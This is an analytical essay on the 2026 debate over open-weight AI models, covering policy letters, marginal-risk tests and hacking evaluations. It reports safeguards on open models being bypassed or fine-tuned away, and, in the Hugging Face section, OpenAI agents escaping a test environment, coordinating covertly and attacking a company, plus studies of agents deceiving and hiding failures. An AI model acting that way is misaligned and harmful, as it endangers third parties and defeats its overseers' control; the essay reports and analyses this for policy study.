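Anthropic has always kept its models closed and has mostly asked for the same things. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, alongside Bengio and Russell, two weeks after his company launched Claude 2. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require testing and auditing of powerful new models, and fund research on measuring what models can do.

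He didn't ask for a ban on open models. He thought smaller ones were fine, but said developers who kept publishing larger ones were going down a dangerous path, because they couldn't monitor how people used a model or withdraw it.

These views predate serious competition from open models. Amodei raised his concern about biological attacks in 2023, when no open model threatened Claude's sales much, so he can't have invented it in response to Kimi. But he was already selling a closed model and could have foreseen that free ones would catch up.

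Some of Anthropic's proposals since then would apply only to large companies. In July 2025 it suggested transparency requirements for developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital, according to PPC Land, a trade site for marketers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company has also backed state AI laws and called for a regulator to screen advanced models before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

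### Who signed the letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American newspapers and websites reported that some officials wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open models. The industry responded with a letter dated 24 July, which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared in his first post on X.

Reports conflict on who signed the letter, mostly because they counted on different days. The original document, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and Mozilla. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on it, which agrees with Lichtenberg's report that afternoon, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* later listed OpenAI but not Google. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario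 Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported on the Monday that OpenAI and Google had both signed over the weekend after first abstaining.

By 3 August, the official page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. PPC Land and Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* both give 77, including Google and OpenAI, and present them all as first-day signatories. Both counts probably come from a later copy of the list.

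### The letter's claims and Amodei's answers

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed with more of the letter than the coverage suggested.

The signatories first argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for simple tasks. Amodei agrees and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

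Next they claim that open weights increase competition, both among developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Amodei agrees, "at least for some use cases", though he doesn't say which. The third claim is that customers get more control, because they can keep their data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one provider. Amodei accepts this without reservation, and would have found it hard to deny, since a government order had just taken two of Anthropic's own models away from customers for almost three weeks.

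The main disagreement is about safety. The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on only a few creates single points of failure. Open models, they say, let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards.

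Amodei rejects the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology. "Necessarily" is his word, and he was partly refuting a claim the signatories hadn't made. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". However, they list the ways open models help defenders and hardly discuss how much the same models help attackers, so they don't make the comparison that matters.

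The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and says that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful cases. Amodei endorses the same phrase, but the signatories mainly worry that governments will go too far, while he worries that they won't do enough.

The letter's requests are modest. It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" made the letter easy to sign, because the letter doesn't say when a restriction would be timely. OpenAI could agree to it and still ask for a government framework to evaluate new models.

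It comes closest to a standard when it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, this would rule out mandatory tests before release, since a test shows what a model could do before anyone has done it. But a test result might also count as a demonstration, in which case Amodei and the signatories don't disagree on this point. The text doesn't make clear which reading the signatories intended, and the more than 270 of them may not all have intended the same one.

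### Amodei's three requests

Amodei's own proposals are about chips, distillation and testing. Each would help Anthropic commercially to some extent, though by different routes.

He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. The most dangerous model, he writes, may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Nvidia would lose sales under this policy, and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors. Zuckerberg also supports chip controls, so companies' positions on the policy don't always match their positions on open weights.

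He also wants government action against industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic already bans the accounts it catches, but says it can often identify them only after much of the copying is done, according to PPC Land. Stopping distillation on this scale would protect the money Anthropic has spent on training, the way a patent protects a drug company, and make it harder for rivals to produce cheap models that are almost as good.

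Finally, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). He praises industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also says that testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous, rather than this being decided in advance. Of his requests, this one would constrain Anthropic the most, because its models would be among the first to need testing.

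### Who gains from cheap models, and who from scarce ones

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was unconvinced by that month's high-minded language. She noted that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Those interests differ by type of firm.

| Firms | What they sell | How open models affect them |
|---|---|---|
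| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Processors for training and running models | More organisations run models themselves and buy chips |
| Cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Rented computing power | Customers rent machines to run open models, but may buy less access to closed ones |
| Application builders, such as Replit and Perplexity | Products that rely on AI models | Costs fall, and builders can bargain with closed labs |
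| Integrators, such as Palantir | Systems that put AI to work inside governments and companies | They can offer clients a model that the client controls |
| Closed labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to models that few others can match | Prices come under pressure |

Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some pressure on prices, which he thought everyone would welcome. Nvidia has a longer-term reason to favor open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its largest customers, but both want to rely on it less, and OpenAI and others are designing their own chips. Thousands of smaller firms running open models would be much less likely to design chips.

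Palantir's position is just as easy to explain. According to the newsletter AI Central, its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained on 1 July that the way labs charge for AI had "gone completely wrong". Palantir then announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies. It signed the letter a few weeks later.

Some firms have interests on both sides, so readers can't predict from the table what they will do. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and would profit if it could charge more. Yet all four signed a letter that Anthropic refused to sign. They may have judged that they had more to gain from cheap models than from investing in Anthropic, or they may simply have agreed with the letter.

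One can also find a selfish motive for almost any position. A security company such as CrowdStrike, another signatory, would probably sell more if open models made attacks more common, and would also look good if they helped defenders. We can't infer from its signature which will happen. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

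### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owned part of Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". In July 2026 Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to get rid of their open-source competitors.

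Sacks argues, as Fortune (2026) summarised it in August, that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate start-ups and open models. The claim about "only Anthropic" is weak, because Google and OpenAI could pay for safety tests just as easily. The exemption for less capable models would also cover most start-ups. His argument is stronger for developers who are approaching the frontier and want to publish their weights, because the exemption doesn't help them and they are the competitors a closed lab would most like to be without.

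Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that banning American businesses from using these models would be pointless, since the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

An Axios article of 20 July, cited by PPC Land, casts some doubt on this account. In it, an anonymous source claimed that top labs, or people allied with them, had been asking officials for a ban on open-source models every few months, but didn't name the labs. If the source is right, either Anthropic was one of them and Amodei's denial is false, or someone else has been asking for a ban without admitting it in public. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly observes that nobody will admit to leading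 the side opposed to open weights. The source's claim isn't enough to settle the matter, though records of the meetings would help.

### When companies speak against their interests

A company's statement is more persuasive when it would hurt the company's interests. If a purely selfish company would have said the same thing, the statement is no evidence of sincerity, however generous it sounds.

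OpenAI's signature fails this test. OpenAI had good selfish reasons to sign, even though it sells closed models and its support for open weights looks like a sacrifice. Forlini suggests that it was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. The administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule used against Moonshot could later be used against OpenAI. Signing also left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to refuse, and the letter didn't oblige OpenAI to publish anything or drop its complaints about distillation.

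Google's signature proves little for similar reasons. It regularly publishes smaller open models, and it rents out computing power to people who run them.

Requests for rules that would bind the company making them are better evidence. In the weeks before the letter, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions. The two labs sell similar products, so if strict rules were simply good business for closed labs, both should have wanted the stricter version. OpenAI had also opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, even though developers of open models were among those with the most to lose from it.

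This comparison counts against the theory that closed labs want heavy regulation because it hurts open ones. Anthropic may still have a commercial motive, since it sells itself to businesses as the careful lab and public test reports might help it win customers. A company that supports regulation in general can also resist a regulator's decision about its own product. Before Anthropic's models went offline in June, the White House had pointed out a security flaw, and Anthropic disputed, perhaps rightly, how serious it was.

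On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI deliberately. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives the number of signatures as 1,324. Many of these people presumably own shares in their companies, and a slowdown would lower the value of those shares and give open developers time to catch up. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, so they gave up little at the time.

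Amodei's opposition to a ban is harder to assess. He gave up a policy that, by his own account, would have protected his business, and his public statement makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to support such a policy later. But he gave up less than it seems, because limits on chips and distillation would weaken the same Chinese developers that a ban would shut out, and in every country rather than only the United States. Anthropic could sincerely want both limits for national security and still gain much of the protection from competition that Amodei says he never wanted.

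## How much danger does publishing weights add?

Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones, and the companies that signed the July letter want protections tied to demonstrated harm. There was little evidence for either to use in 2024. In July of that year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence and be ready to act on it.

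The evidence has improved since then, mostly on hacking. British and American government testers have measured how far open models trail closed ones. In August 2026 a Chinese company published a model that, on one test, nearly matched the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general sale that April. Researchers know less about biology, where a single attack could kill far more people.

### What a developer gives up

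A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If gpt-oss had had a similar fault, OpenAI could only have asked people to stop using it.

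The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, and think that enough further training will defeat those of any model, so a developer can only make the work tedious.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible, as Anthropic can with Claude, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates (2026)*. If criminals were using open models every day, researchers might therefore not know, so a lack of reported disasters isn't very reassuring. Researchers have traced one kind of misuse, probably because the results circulate. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

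Finally, the developer can't repair the copies. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who builds a product on an open model inherits its flaws. The product may use a version that one company altered and another passed on, possibly in another country. A fix from the original developer may never reach it, and any of the companies in between could have added new flaws.

All of this is also true of GPT-2, which hardly anyone fears. To show that a release is dangerous, one also has to show that the model could do serious harm without its safeguards, and that people who would misuse it couldn't do nearly as well without the model.

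### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors built a test around that last condition in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the 2024 paper that asked critics of open release to show its marginal risk. The test consists of six questions. Applied to hacking in late 2026, it looks roughly like this:

| Question | Answer for attacks on software |
|---|---|
| Who would misuse the model, and how? | A criminal gang has it find flaws in a company's software and write programs that exploit them |
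| How large is the risk without open models? | Gangs already buy hacking tools, hire programmers and try to trick closed models |
| What defences exist already? | Companies repair flaws, ask for a second proof of identity at login and keep backups offline |
| How much does the open model add? | Disputed, and the subject of most of the tests |
| How easily can defenders deal with the addition? | They can run the same model and find the flaws first, if they can also repair them in time |
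| What is uncertain or assumed? | Most tests use simulated networks that nobody is defending |

Kapoor and his co-authors reviewed the existing research in 2024 and found it too thin to show how much open models added to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Evidence that a model will describe something dangerous doesn't establish added risk if people can find the same information with a search engine.

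Anthropic has since run biology trials that avoid this mistake. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The difference between the groups' plans measures what Claude adds to the internet. A developer testing a new open model in 2026 would need a control group that could also use existing open models, because these are already available online.

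Closed models belong in the baseline too, but only to the extent that they help attackers. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on hacking and biology, and it refused none of the harmful tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A closed model can therefore be more capable than an open one and still be less useful to a criminal. Developers who say their open model adds no danger because a better closed one exists have to show that criminals can get help from the closed one.

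### When small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one way to judge a release, but warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable.

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the number of people able to carry out a serious attack by no more than 10 per cent. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so if eight developers in a row publish models that each raise the number by 10 per cent, it more than doubles without any developer breaking the rule.

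Open models in 2026 followed a similar sequence, though nobody knows how many attackers each release added. In June, GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then outscored it on exploit tasks in US government tests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 in August. Each company could say, fairly accurately, that its model was only slightly better than what people could already download.

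A developer might reply that it controls only its own releases. If Moonshot is about to publish a similar model, Z.ai protects the public for a few weeks at most by holding back. That's a reasonable point about Z.ai's choice, but Moonshot can say the same about Z.ai, and then no developer ever has a reason to hold back. One remedy would be to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what anyone could download at the start of 2025. A government could then see how far the total risk had risen, but not which developer should have stopped, and it would have to adjust the result as defences improved.

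### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves as released, which is of limited use if an attacker can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test for this risk. They trained one copy on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They then compared these copies with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk.

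The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields, so OpenAI concluded that it was also below "High". But the margin was small in some areas. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points to a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

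OpenAI judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but not substantially. By the marginal-risk standard, that's a good reason to publish. But this kind of small increase worries Bengio and colleagues. A new model may be only slightly more capable than its rivals because they are all weak or because they are all nearly as good as experts, and on this test they were nearly as good as experts.

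The experiment has two other weaknesses. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it chose the threshold and ran the tests itself, although it published its method. Its researchers also had to predict what anyone could ever do with the model, whereas attackers can keep trying for years with techniques that nobody had invented in 2025. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A closed developer has the same problem, but it can restrict or withdraw its model after release.

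### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

If people can train safeguards away, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed.

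The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training. Its main drawback was that it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with the right documents could make up for some of the missing knowledge, though finding them is part of what makes such an attack hard. The models were also tiny by current standards (Kimi K3.1 Pro has about four hundred times as many parameters), and Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They also note that OpenAI tried one version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

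Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on whole fields of science and worst on attitudes, such as a willingness to refuse. Hacking is also hard to filter, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write secure software. Removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, reduced the model's hacking skill only slightly. If these results hold for large models, filtering could reduce the biological danger a good deal but the hacking danger only a little. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it, and Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities.

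### How far open models trail

If an open model will eventually match today's best closed one, defenders have until then to prepare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured that period at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that requires a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

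AISI got the higher figure from simulated networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network has about twenty machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did noticeably worse. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it didn't know how to attack or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into.

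The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found a four-month gap in hacking. The gap in general ability was larger, at about six months (CAISI, 2026), so open models seem to be catching up faster in hacking than elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single index. According to Bengio and colleagues, this index showed the best open models about a year behind in late 2025, although their own text describes the gap as less than a year.

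| Tester | Open model | Subject | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, late 2025 | General ability | A year or slightly less |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | 7 months |

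A gap in months doesn't measure how much more the leading model can do, which depends on how fast the field is moving. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. After such a jump, the leading model may be able to exploit flaws that a model four months behind can only find. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July results whether open models would make the same jump.

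A model's price may matter to attackers nearly as much as its ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 a run, an attacker who needs only one success can afford many failures, and a small charity can afford many runs to check its own systems.

### GLM-5.3 and the checks on Anthropic's report

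Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its safety checks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for approved users. But it conceded that it would lose control once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

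*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of September, reports Anthropic's own tests of the model, in which it performed close to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the figures. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

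Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for flaws nobody knew about. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of human work, and running the model cost $20.40.

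In Anthropic's simulations, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers also made an altered copy of the model that refused fewer requests and could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic sells the models that did better in this comparison and wants rules that would affect Z.ai, so it matters whether anyone else reached the same conclusion. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

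Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the thirteen simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Irregular didn't repeat Anthropic's experiments, but it supports the two main claims, that the model can carry out complex attacks and that its refusals offer little protection.

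Irregular's results also show that how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models depends on which model it is compared with. In a separate assessment that was not identical, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios. Anthropic had compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, and the best closed models had improved by the autumn. GLM-5.3 can be nearly as good as the model that alarmed governments in the spring and still be far behind the leaders. The comparison with the April model is the relevant one for a company that hasn't patched its software since the spring.

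The tests may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them, it relied partly on code it remembered from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but it can't do this with unfamiliar software. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so this may not affect the comparison much. Memory also can't explain how the model found previously unknown browser flaws for Anthropic's researchers, although skilled people were guiding it at the time.

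Some observers thought the alarm was overdone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, cites a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so on 20 on average with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3, released a month later, succeeded in about one attempt in eight on the same benchmark. The testers may have counted success differently, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Still, the July result was good evidence about open models at the time, but by September it no longer held for open models in general.

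The cost of running the full model gives some protection. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes that the model needs a lot of computing power, which rules out a teenager with a gaming computer. But an organised gang could rent the machines, and the $20.40 attack used only the smaller version.

### Do defenders gain more from wide access?

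The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is plausible for software, because finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google system that finds unknown flaws and reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Open models can do similar work for organisations with less money. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, and it cost about half as much to run.

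The most impressive figure for AI-assisted defence comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The organisations given access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, by Anthropic's count. They did this before attackers had anything comparable, an advantage they would have lost if Anthropic had published the weights. This shows that defenders benefit from having a strong model first, whereas the letter claims that they benefit when everyone has one. But the organisations that Anthropic left out got no head start and might have been better off with an open model.

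After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Once the repair is published, attackers can use it to locate the flaw on machines that haven't been updated. GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to exploit two known flaws, so a hospital that installs updates once a month would be exposed for most of that month. Zhang adds that defenders have to cover every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also tolerate a model that is often wrong, but a defender who lets an unreliable model change a power station's software may cause the failure they were trying to prevent.

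Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on how quickly defenders can act. A cloud company that updates its own servers within hours could easily gain more than its attackers, but a town council running software that its maker no longer supports probably won't, whatever model it can download.

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against. Amodei replies to the letter that such an attack may take far less time than the defence against it. AI might speed up the development of a vaccine, but factories would still need time to make it and clinics to administer it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI might increase it.

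Some defences work before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile medicines and watch for unusual outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to limits on access, but none of these defences requires the public to have a model's weights. A vaccine laboratory can apply for access to a closed model, and a screening company can use an ordinary one.

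Biologists lose useful help when models refuse too many questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and some of the people who ask such questions are doctors and students. Refusals inconvenience them, but that harm is small compared with even a slight increase in the chance of a pandemic. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore much stronger for software than for biology, and a single policy for both will probably be too strict for software or too loose for biology.

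### The breach at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't meant to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

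When Hugging Face's staff began to investigate, they got refusals from the American closed models. Axios reports that the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai had released that model less than a month earlier.

The attack on Hugging Face is a strong example for supporters of open models. It came from models whose weights no outsider had, so keeping weights private didn't protect the company. Safeguards on other closed models then hindered its investigation. An investigator who pastes in an attacker's code looks much like an attacker, and a model that refuses as readily as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's test will often refuse both. GLM-5.2 was useful because it rarely refused, which is also why SaferAI found it worrying.

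OpenAI's slowness also weakens the argument about monitoring, because a closed developer's ability to watch its models makes the public safer only if the developer uses it. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems, but the company didn't work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

Once OpenAI knew, though, it contained the agents and later paused some of its training. If someone had run the same number of agents on downloaded copies of an equally capable model, investigators would have had to find every machine involved, and nobody could have stopped the owner from starting again. Chinese open models have also misbehaved. Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. The Straits Times adds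 that there was no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control by itself, as the American ones had. But someone who downloads a model to attack a company only needs it to follow instructions.

GLM-5.2's usefulness to defenders is also a limited argument for publishing weights. Hugging Face needed a model that would carry out its requests at short notice. A closed lab could have provided one by approving incident investigators in advance, but the labs hadn't done that in time, so only the open model worked. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being some months behind the frontier, which supports publishing models at its level. It is much weaker support for publishing a model that can break into a browser by itself.

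## How would licences, tests and release limits apply to open models?

A government might want companies to keep publishing models like GLM-5.2 but hold back any that can break into a browser by themselves. It would have to identify the dangerous models before release, because it can't get the weights back afterwards. Many of the proposed measures assume that the developer still controls the model after release. Open developers can meet some of the requirements as well as closed developers can, but others are impossible for them.

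### Permission to train and permission to release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023, is probably the best-known proposal. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to report their work to a regulator, and the regulator to have some way of enforcing the standards, such as fines or a licence requirement for the riskiest models.

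Under a deployment licence, a developer trains a model, assesses its risks, lets outsiders test it and hands over the results. The regulator studies them and can refuse the licence. A development licence comes before there is a model to test, so the regulator has to judge the company instead, for example by how well it guards its weights.

Moonshot could apply for either licence on much the same terms as Anthropic, but the licences would work differently after release. Anderljung and his co-authors expected developers to keep monitoring their models and respond to what they learned. If a regulator revoked Anthropic's licence, customers could lose Claude the same day, whereas anyone with a copy of Kimi could keep using it after Moonshot lost its licence. The regulator can stop an open model only before release, and an official who expects to be blamed for a disaster will probably refuse a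 licence whenever the evidence is unclear. A licensing law could therefore make open weights much harder to publish, even if the law never mentioned them.

In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors suggested several alternatives to full release besides deep access for outside researchers. A company could give the public a say in its decisions or give away some of its profits. A developer could also send the weights only to approved users, which would suit the hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers. But any approved user can leak the weights. Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

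### Duties that an open developer can carry out

It is sensible to assign duties to whoever can perform them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a voluntary guide from Berkeley. They want each organisation to take on the tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the chain from developer to user.

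| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can test the model with its safeguards on | Can test, but has to include altered copies |
| Publish documents | Can do it | Can do it, and outsiders can check more of the claims |
| Guard the weights | For as long as it keeps the model | Until publication |
| Report incidents | Can search its own records | Can report what it hears about |
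| Monitor users | Can do it | Cannot, though firms that host the model can watch their own customers |
| Repair a flaw | Can update every customer's service | Can publish a new version |
| Withdraw the model | Can do it | Can only remove its own download page |

An open developer can take every step that comes before release but few of those that come after. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, reached much the same conclusion in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker can undo a model's safety training with a few harmful examples, and can get the model to write them.

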